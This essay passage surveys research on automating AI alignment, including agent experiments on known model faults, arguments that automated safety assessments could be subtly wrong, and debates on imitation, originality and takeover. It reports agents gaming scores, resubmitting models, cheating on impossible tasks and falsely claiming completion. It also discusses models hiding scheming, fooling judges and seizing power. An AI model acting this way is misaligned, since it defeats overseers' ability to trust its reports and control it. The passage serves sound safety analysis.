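Several of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers could still understand all the methods, and they say checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because nothing would then favour methods that people can follow.

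None of the methods needed a new concept. The project relied on two concepts that Collin Burns and colleagues had published in 2023: a weak model can stand in for human supervisors, and the recovered gap measures success. Humans chose the problem, built the score and caught the cheating, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, considered proposing research directions the only meaningful role left to a human in the study. Anthropic tested the value of human directions a few months later.

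### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten well-known faults in small open models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), lying under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and had about half an hour on one processor to test each method. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

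Each fault had three to five tests. For test $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed, and then took the geometric mean over all $n$ tests:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad \text{total} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes half the distance on two tests and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't score well by improving only on the easy tests.

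For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. An automated auditor, which invents awkward situations and talks to the model, found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison.

When the researchers scored one team of agents on a single test of hidden instructions, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that test. On two related tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. The agents had improved the score without fixing the fault, and the researchers could see this only because other tests of the same fault already existed.

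The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the methods also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating.

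In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. This is the closest either study came to aligning a leading model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65% score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

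### What human ideas added

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to propose methods. Each had published on at least one of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

The comparison was unfair to the people, who submitted an idea once and never saw a result. Luck also inflates the agents' figure, which is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. This probably reflects the difficulty of getting a training method right the first time as much as the quality of the ideas.

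The researchers also tested whether giving the agents the human ideas improved their results. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's proposal, which they had to implement faithfully before changing it. In 30 others, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but this difference disappeared after about 20 attempts, and the final results were no better.

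Human ideas may still have made a difference. Both groups of agents had a survey of published research, and people presumably wrote nearly all of that research. In a run on sycophancy without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% in a run with it. With one run of each kind, this difference is only suggestive. The experiment shows that the 28 researchers added little to what the agents could already find.

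The best human idea and the best AI idea for reducing deception were both to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and both proposals cited the same 2024 paper on that approach. The agent's main refinement was to include pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The human proposal concentrated training on the prompts where the model gave in to pressure. Both are sensible improvements to a known technique. In a well-studied area, experienced people seem to recombine the literature much as the agents do.

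The agents could produce less predictable ideas when the researchers required it. By default, 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. In two extra runs, a language model judge rejected any proposal it rated too predictable. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. These methods did at least as well on the main score. In the audit, the more novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

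Some of that rise is probably an artefact, because the judges that rated the winners were similar to the one that had filtered them. On the rating scale, scores in the 60s mean an unexpected combination of known parts, or a new component made from them, while scores above 80 are for a mechanism that a literature search doesn't turn up. So even if the whole rise is real, it is evidence that agents can be pushed towards better examples of grade 2.

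### Where nobody can keep a reliable score

Both studies worked because people already knew what to measure. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, who was one of the inventors of debate, consider what happens when they don't. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI agents could produce a convincing and badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The argument goes roughly like this:

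1. Before developers deploy a new model, they need an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues an objective of its own.
2. They can't measure this directly, because that would mean putting the model in a position to do serious harm and seeing what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
3. Somebody then has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the new model. The task has no clear criteria, and human judgement of it is biased as well as uncertain.
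4. Agents that learn from human approval will make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.
5. The assessment combines many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.
6. In most sciences, later work would expose the error. Here the developers might deploy the model first.

Selection alone can produce the fourth step, even if the agents aren't dishonest. Suppose agents write 100 flawed papers, 50 with obvious mistakes and 50 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones. Five papers with obvious mistakes and 45 with subtle ones get through, so 90% of the remaining mistakes are subtle. If developers then train the agents on what the reviewers approved, the next 100 flawed papers will contain a larger share of subtle mistakes.

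Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI is stronger because training applies it directly. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29%. These figures support the claim that models aim for approval when they can't succeed, but not yet the claim that their errors get past careful reviewers, since people can still catch errors like these fairly easily.

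Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers don't look for those. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", so that the model under examination can tell it is being tested. Agents can also write far more than reviewers can read carefully. And a solution for very capable systems might rest on concepts that people don't have and can't follow. This last problem arises only if AI can make conceptual breakthroughs, which the sceptics deny. If it can, reviewers will find its work harder to check, at least until they have learned the new concepts.

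Their case is itself conceptual research, and no experiment has compared undetected errors in human and AI alignment papers. Its most disputable step is the comparison with people, since human reviewers and authors also share blind spots. The April study offers some support, because agents found ways of gaming the score that none of its designers had thought of. But those designers had correct answers to compare with, which someone judging whether ten experiments rule out scheming does not have.

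### Ten papers with one assumption

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result about a new model. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, every experiment will give a reassuring result, whether the model is safe or scheming. If the theory is right, an experiment will always give a reassuring result when the model is safe, and will do so half the time when it is scheming.

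A single paper's chance of reassuring people about a scheming model is therefore

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

A reader who began with even odds that the model was scheming, and who treated the ten papers as independent, would multiply:

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025, \qquad P(\text{scheming}) = \frac{0.0025}{1 + 0.0025} \approx 0.25\%.$$

But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten. The correct calculation is

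$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.101, \qquad P(\text{scheming}) = \frac{0.101}{1 + 0.101} \approx 9.2\%.$$

The real risk is more than 35 times the estimate, even though no paper contains a mistake and each one could have stated its 10% doubt openly. The risk can't fall below about 9.1% until somebody tests the theory itself, no matter how many more papers of the same kind are written.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about known shared assumptions, like the one in this example, than about those nobody has noticed. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share many unnoticed assumptions, and comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the connections. A new ability in the next model could also undermine a whole group of papers at once if they had all treated that ability as out of scope.

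An agent that can question assumptions would be very useful here, and the models' tendency to combine existing methods is a handicap. Ten more studies of that kind would hardly affect the 9%, but one good argument that the shared theory might be false, with a way to test it, could completely change the assessment.

### Recognising a good idea, and noticing a missing one

An optimist might reply that experts only need to recognise a good idea when an AI states it, which is usually easier than having the idea themselves. If so, developers could reward models for ideas that experts endorse, and conceptual research would become a bit more like the kinds that can be checked.

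In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, the commenter who raised the neurotransmitter example accepted part of this. When a model explains what an analysis overlooks, an expert can usually tell whether the model is right. But when the model reports that the analysis looks fine, the expert can't tell whether the model has missed anything. The commenter had already seen language models praise an analysis without mentioning that it was confused about a key concept. Rewarding a model for every valid insight doesn't reveal how many it leaves out.

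Carlsmith replied that the same is true of research on making AI more capable. A lab that asks a model for a better network design can measure whether the suggestion works, but it doesn't know what better designs the model failed to suggest. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other fields, and general doubts about training didn't seem enough. The commenter largely agreed.

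That is a fair answer about how hard it is to build a useful researcher, but omissions can do more harm in alignment research than in capabilities research. A lab that misses a better design loses some time, but developers who rely on a flawed safety case may not get a second try, as Carlsmith himself says. Another commenter made the more general point that people will eventually be able to tell from revenue or chip production whether AI has become more capable, but may have only their own fallible judgement to tell whether it is aligned. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

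A third participant suggested two lower standards for a trained model. It could be expected to mention the considerations it knows about, or to raise the important ones at least as well as human researchers do. Researchers could measure the second by collecting papers whose flaws became known only after the model's training data ended, and comparing how often the model and human experts find them.

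A method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed. Suppose two reviewers read a safety assessment separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The first reviewer found two-thirds of the second one's flaws, so 20 is probably about two-thirds of the total, which makes the total about 30. Together they have listed 25, so about five remain. The method works only if the reviewers are independent. Two copies of a model might have 14 flaws in common instead of 10, and the estimated total would then be about 21, the same number they had listed. They would appear to have missed nothing, even if a shared blind spot had made both miss a hundred flaws. Replacing one copy with a human, or with a model trained very differently, would make the estimate more trustworthy.

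Recognising a stated idea can also be hard. One participant in the discussion argued that some people are good at judging ideas from hints, plausibility and consistency, while others need overwhelming evidence. Geologists who saw early that the continents move could keep collecting evidence until their opponents gave in. Philosophers with a good idea can't do this, so people with bad ideas keep their jobs and hire others who agree with them. On this view, even when a few people recognise a good concept, as Felix Klein's generation did with Riemann's lecture, everyone else still has to know whom to believe.

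Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good. A developer who wants a model to match the best human experts at research must first decide who those experts are. A model that learns from their ratings will learn their preferences along with their insight.

### Learning from easier tasks, and breaking up hard ones

If people can't reliably judge the hardest research, developers might train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better one. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. And checking whether the skill carried over requires judging the harder task, which people can't reliably do.

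Carlsmith suggests getting indirect evidence. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Success would be some reason to trust it on level three. It would not be proof, because in the April study a method that did very well on chat and maths did only half as well on code. Success on the easier levels also means little if the model is deliberately behaving well when people can check.

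Carlsmith also mentions imitation as a possible solution. If a model learned to reproduce a trusted alignment researcher's work closely enough, people might reasonably trust it as they would the researcher, even on questions where they can't check the answers. Sceptics complain that these models imitate, but here imitation would be an advantage, because an imitator would be less likely to produce arguments that merely look good to a reviewer. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this works. No alignment researcher has written nearly as much text as a language model normally learns from, and each round of training for approval would make the model less like the researcher.

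The other main remedy is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them alone. People might break a question into smaller ones, or listen to two models debate it. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, however many pieces they divided it into. But he points out that the first goal is only to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

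Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that need judgement. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one, and experts would disagree about that too. Breaking up the assessment still helps if each question is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is harder. Debate was designed for arguments where the conclusion follows if every step is right, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily, so debates about the ten papers in the earlier example could all reach the right verdict and still leave people with the estimate of 0.25%.

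Researchers can at least test these remedies where somebody knows the answer. Carlsmith proposes hiding recent string theory results from a model, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach them. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measuring whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them. Such experiments would turn part of a conceptual problem into a task that can be scored, the kind agents are already good at. But people would have to plant the errors or already know the results, so the tests can't cover a mistake nobody has thought of.

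## What this means for plans to automate alignment research

AI companies decided to hand much of alignment research to AI before they knew how well people could check the results. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

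OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never got it, which suggests that a lab's promises about safety resources are unreliable. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. The programme had lasted ten months, which is too short to show whether the idea was any good. Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on the same plan.

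The fourth premise of the sceptic's argument is that alignment needs conceptual breakthroughs. If alignment doesn't need them, a system that only recombines ideas might be good enough for such a plan to succeed.

### What the plans assume about new ideas

Leike had described the plan in 2022. He argued that a permanent solution to alignment might be beyond human ability, so researchers should aim for a "minimal viable product", meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the next, more capable one. In a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said one of his main reasons for optimism was that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. On this view, AI can supply the new ideas, and people only need to recognise the good ones.

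Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more optimistic, despite its title. In Anthropic's automated audits, its models' behaviour improved a lot over six months of 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour. By then Claude was writing nearly all of the alignment team's research code, and it had been passing the team's brainstorming interview since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leike expects the automated researcher to come from a series of small improvements to models like these. He thinks it only has to be as good as the people who build it, and more trustworthy, because if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI researcher at their level.

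He admits that the team spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers nobody can score reliably, and made little progress. Exercising research taste is one such task. If taste proves hard to automate, he suggests training models on examples of it, or letting them try many things that a person with better taste would skip and then filtering the findings. So he assumes either that models will learn to have good ideas or that trying many ideas can make up for having few good ones.

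Carlsmith adopts Leike's goal of an "alignment MVP", but worries more about the research that people can't check by experiment or proof. In his plan, developers first automate the experimental work, where bad results are easier to catch. They then use a huge amount of that work to improve the ways people evaluate AI, such as debate, tools for reading a model's internal activity, and studies of how behaviour in easy cases carries over to hard ones. They rely on AI for conceptual research only after that. This requires that people and early AI systems can already supply whatever untestable ideas the first automated researcher needs, because otherwise developers would need the researcher in order to build it.

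*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to all such plans on the grounds that companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, which they apparently don't think they can solve themselves, and propose to solve it with a method nobody has ever used. That description is fair, but Carlsmith has a good answer to part of the objection. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an excellent alignment researcher, so building an aligned researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence without help should therefore think they could build an aligned researcher. But a critic can accept this argument and conclude that people can't build either one.

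A commenter on the online version of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* thinks that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research ourselves. The commenter also thinks that doing a lot of it ourselves may be a great way to learn how to automate it.

### Whether alignment needs a breakthrough

One alignment researcher has argued that solutions to hard scientific problems usually contain an insight that its discoverer can explain compellingly. Listeners may doubt that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, but they can see at once that it would be a big discovery if it were true. The researcher looked for such an insight in the main alignment proposals and found none powerful enough for the hardest version of the problem. For example, some proposals have people supervise AI by breaking complex tasks into parts. But people already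 do that whenever they evaluate something, so the insight would have to be about how to break the tasks up.

In most of machine learning, researchers can try things without much theory and keep whatever improves the score. The same researcher thinks this fails for alignment, because training that pushes towards general intelligence also pushes towards misalignment. Without a strong insight to guide them, people will tend to end up with proposals whose flaws they can no longer see.

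This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but some historical breakthroughs may not fit it. The researcher offered Turing machines as a possible counterexample, since even after Turing explained the whole construction, a reader could have wondered whether it was interesting or just complicated. Physicists first saw quantisation as a trick to make the equations work. Another commenter pointed out that insights look clean mainly in hindsight, after years of work have turned them into theories.

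A different reply was that alignment is engineering. Spaceflight was very hard, and so was getting from vacuum tubes to modern chips, but engineers succeeded by improving many components and fitting them together. Asking which component solved the hard part would be a mistake. Carlsmith makes the related point that the designers of rockets and nuclear reactors needed deep understanding but could test nearly all of it by experiment or mathematics. If alignment is like that, it may need breakthroughs as big as relativity but not much research that people can judge only by argument.

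The comparison is weakest where a full test would be too dangerous. Engineers can learn from a few rockets that explode, but a developer can't safely find out whether a superintelligence will take over by giving it the opportunity. Carlsmith does expect that such a system would be much easier to confine if people only examined its internals and didn't try to use it for anything.

The recent evidence mostly supports those who expect steady experimental work to be enough, but only for models whose work people can still follow. Leike calls aligning these models alignment "on easy mode". Researchers can read what today's models write, which helps them create training data and notice when a test is misleading. With much more capable systems, he says, alignment work would feel like improving the score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. He considers this problem unsolved and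 wants to leave it largely to the automated researcher.

So the fourth premise could be true of superintelligence but false of the automated researcher. Carlsmith thinks something close to this. He assumes that making superintelligence safe will take a lot more conceptual research, but he is "cautiously optimistic" that the first automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. One commenter called this a crux and worried about an unintentional shell game, in which the hard work always seems to fall either before or after the automated researcher is built, whichever isn't being discussed. Carlsmith answered that readers could assume a researcher good enough to replace people entirely, and his analysis would hardly change. But a more capable researcher is presumably harder to build, which makes it harder to be confident that no new concepts are needed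 to build it.

The premise is therefore plausible for the final goal but unproven for the first step. Experts' intuitions don't settle the question either. Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but the AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 didn't need any.

### Four cases

If alignment does need new concepts at some point, the plans depend on whether AI can produce them and whether people can recognise the good ones. Both are matters of degree and may vary between parts of the field, but the four extreme cases are useful for seeing the different ways the plans can fail.

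**If AI can produce new concepts and people can recognise them**, every plan works in principle. Leike's filtering would find the good ideas, and Carlsmith's careful ordering would be less necessary. The remaining risks are practical. People need time to learn a new concept before they can judge what follows from it, and they may not have much if AI capabilities are improving quickly.

**AI can't produce new concepts, but people can recognise them.** The original Superalignment plan fails here, because "the rest of the problem" includes the one thing the AI researcher can't do. Leike has a fallback, which is that AI could do all the engineering while people supply the taste. If AI does a share $a$ of the work $s$ times faster, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

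$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

Leike says that decisions based on taste take very little of his team's time. If they take 5%, and AI does everything else a hundred times faster, research goes about 17 times faster, which would help enormously. But the time people spend on taste today may be a poor guide to how much they will need, because a team tends to work on problems where it already knows what to try. If the field is missing a concept that would take people 20 years to find, faster engineering might shorten the search a little by producing more surprising results to think about. Carlsmith's route would also stop partway, with AI running excellent experiments while people still did the conceptual work.

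**AI can produce new concepts, but people can't recognise the good ones.** This is the most dangerous case, since the project would look successful. Models would propose new theories of alignment, some of them correct, and people would choose the most persuasive. Leike expects to avoid this because a human-level AI researcher would work in his team's own field, so the team could understand its work. Jacob Pfau, who helped write the paper arguing that automated research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, doubts that this understanding will last. Human researchers learn what is worth pursuing from the work they have seen, and find it hard to explain how they judge it. A model that does many papers' worth of research in a week will develop this kind of judgment much faster. People would then have to let the model choose the direction of the research using judgment they can't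 inspect, or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

Leike replied to an earlier version of this worry that most such judgement calls don't matter much, and that people would still review the important results. That seems right for choosing what to plot, but wrong for choosing which theory to build on. Carlsmith designed his route with this problem in mind, and it is probably the best of the plans for this case, because it tries to improve people's judgement before they have to rely on it. Nobody knows whether experiments on oversight can improve it enough, and Carlsmith says they might show that even the best methods don't go very far.

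If alignment needs new concepts that AI can't produce and people couldn't recognise anyway, no version of the plan leads to a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith names two alternatives. People could choose not to build superintelligence, or they could increase human ability directly, for example by emulating human brains on computers, which might give better researchers who already have human values. He thinks either would probably require holding back AI development for a long time. Automated experiments could still help persuade people to stop by producing evidence that the situation is this bad.

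AI that lacks original ideas could still be dangerous. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts, and that developers will therefore have a capable researcher before they face the worst danger. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith accepted that AI might become able to seize power before it could do such research, but he wasn't focusing on that case. It should be a central case for a sceptic about AI creativity, because taking power mostly requires persuasion, planning and hacking, none of which needs a new concept.

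### Why imitators might be safe, and what originality might cost

Imitation may be a handicap for conceptual research, but some researchers consider it the best safety feature language models have, because most people aren't trying to destroy humanity and a good imitation of a person wouldn't be either.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter give the simplest form of the argument that imitators are safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Training penalises such differences, so the better it works, the safer the system should be.

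Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary. In one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting people well sometimes requires choosing what to think about. He says part of the network would make those choices in order to predict accurately, and it could predict most accurately by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. A theory on which its choices also control a machine on Earth is more complicated and explains the past no better, so they conclude that the part would have no reason to attempt a takeover.

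That is fairly convincing for a system that only makes predictions, but less so for an agent whose outputs change the files and web pages it reads next. The simple argument also has a gap. No human has ever been able to make thousands of copies of themselves, so the training data can't show what people would do with that power. The argument also covers only imitators, so it gives no assurance about a model once developers have trained it heavily by reward.

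Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, accepts that imitators are not ruthless by default but argues that this won't help. An AI that can invent new scientific paradigms must have some way to find the right actions among many useless ones, and he thinks only two ways work in practice. It can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search uses any means that work unless someone builds in a reason not to, so a rule against lying, for example, becomes a rule against getting caught.

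His claim about originality follows from this. Imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge, he argues, so developers will keep going until they have something that can. A system that founds one new field after another needs some measure of success to decide which of its ideas to keep. But each time it learns from that measure, a bit less of its behaviour comes from imitating people. Suppose each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever determines how the system behaves. After 50 rounds, the share left over from imitation is

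$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%.$$

If each round replaced only 1%, about 61% would be left. Byrnes gives no rate, and this simple model leaves out the possibility that a system's existing values influence what it learns next.

The best replies from readers concern that last possibility. They point out that people have invented language, science and everything else since the Stone Age by pursuing results, and that most people are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but he attributes this lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward like that for an AI, and he is working on the problem.

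One reader suggested repeating a model's character training throughout the process so that its good behaviour doesn't wear off. Byrnes replied that such training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest behaviour. If people had always lied after promising honesty, the same training would produce liars. The further a model drifts from human text, the less reason there is to expect the training to work. Developers could instead use a fixed copy of an earlier model as a judge, but he expects a capable learner to find ways to fool it.

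Another reader asked Byrnes how he knew that there were only two explanations for impressive abilities. He replied that he would probably have heard of a third, which is a weak argument. Both explanations can also apply to the same model. Byrnes maintains that current language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, but this is hard to reconcile with how much OpenAI's o1 improved through reward without getting better at predicting text. If reward already matters that much, today's models are an early test of his view, and the results are mixed. Leike recalls that early models with heavy reward training lied and cheated a lot, and that he was getting quite nervous about it in 2025. Their successors had more of the same training and behaved better.

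An automated alignment researcher might need only a few new concepts, with people checking its behaviour after each one, whereas Byrnes's argument is about unlimited learning over the equivalent of centuries. Some trade-off between originality and safety probably remains, because the argument that imitators are safe gets weaker as their behaviour gets less like ours, but a modest amount of originality might reduce safety only slightly.

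### Wyeth's proposal to rely on imitation

Cole Wyeth has tried to get the benefits of imitation without giving up on progress. He worked out the proposal with Abram Demski, who had once asked for counterexamples to Wyeth's scepticism about language models. It runs like this:

1. Start with a person whose values we trust.
2. Build an AI adviser slightly smarter than that person.
3. Let the person consult it only under strict rules, such as asking it to prove a particular statement and having a computer check the proof.
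4. Record what the person does with this help, and train a new AI to imitate it.
5. Put the new AI in the person's place and repeat.

If it works, each successor is a bit more capable than the last and has the same values, because it learns only to imitate someone trustworthy making good use of advice.

The rules have to work even if the adviser is hostile. Wyeth gives an example in which you can take $6 for certain or accept a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten numbers at random and pays $10 if the number has some property that you can't compute but the adviser can. If the adviser proves that seven of the numbers have it, the gamble is worth at least $7 and you should accept. If it proves this for five and stays silent about the others, you might put those at even odds and value the gamble at

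$$0.5 \times \$10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \$10 = \$7.50.$$

But a hostile adviser could have told you about all the winners and kept quiet about the losers, in which case the gamble is worth $5 and you should decline. If you knew that the other five were too hard for the adviser too, you could infer nothing from its silence, and the gamble would be worth $7.50. Knowing an adviser's limits therefore makes its advice more useful, which is why Wyeth wants an adviser only slightly smarter than the person it advises.

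Byrnes objected to the fourth step. He doubts that an imitator with fixed weights can keep learning for years as a person does, so each round of imitation would lose more ability than the advice had added. Developers could give the imitator another way to keep learning, but then it wouldn't be a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety would no longer apply. He compared such a system to a Pac-Man player that learns to be kind to the ghosts by imitating kind people, but soon stops being kind once its developers start training it on the score.

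Wyeth answered that he wanted to improve imitation, not add something to it, because a faithful enough imitation of a person would also keep learning. No current method achieves this, and Byrnes doesn't think any will. Wyeth now weakly expects that small changes, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. That would help with the lost ability but bring back the safety problem, because the model would no longer be learning only from people.

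He has also lost confidence in the proposal for a separate reason. A language model can do a vast amount of calculation during pretraining, so it is very hard to say what an adviser built from one can't compute. Even before he lost confidence, he put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% if everything was done right.

If imitators can't produce new concepts, developers who rely on them get many fast copies of existing researchers, but no ideas that those researchers couldn't have had. If faithful imitators can produce new concepts, Wyeth's proposal has an advantage when people can't recognise good ideas, because they could trust the imitators' work as they would a colleague's. But this requires a kind of imitation that nobody can yet do.

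### Whether capabilities research will be automated first

All these plans assume that alignment research can roughly keep up with research on making AI more capable. Developers have clear measures of capability, including how well a model predicts text, so the worry is that AI will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research.

Carlsmith finds some comfort in how much alignment research has in common with capabilities research. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that make up capabilities research, and a model that flatters its users could also praise a lab's bad plan for building better AI. These faults slow capabilities research too, so companies will spend heavily on fixing them. Drug companies and other businesses will also pay for AI that can do science when the results are hard to score, and alignment researchers could borrow the methods. But he adds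 that this progress might come too late, after AI has already sped up capabilities research and used up most of the time available. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train a model on and few experts to rate its attempts.

The formula used earlier for the speed of research shows how much a fairly small difference could matter. Suppose that each field has ten years of work left at human speed, and that AI does its share a hundred times faster. If AI can do 95% of capabilities research and 80% of alignment research, then

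$$10 \times (0.05 + 0.0095) \approx 0.6 \text{ years}, \qquad 10 \times (0.20 + 0.008) \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

In this example, alignment research goes nearly five times faster than before but still finishes a year and a half too late. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The capabilities figure could be lower if further capabilities progress also needs new concepts. Many alignment experiments also need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

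The commenter on Carlsmith's essay who thought capabilities research might be easier to automate also argued that, because people disagree about how large the risk is, those who worry least will push ahead. The only remedy the commenter could see was laws or social pressure to slow them down. Carlsmith basically agreed. He had already written that restraint would be extremely important even if alignment research could be automated, and in the example above, a pause of a year and a half would close the gap.

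Progress depends on how much labs spend on each kind of research, as well as on how much of the work AI can do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Leike likewise warns that even if the problem is solvable, somebody still has to do the work. On that view, OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it promised may have mattered more than any limit on the ideas its models could generate.
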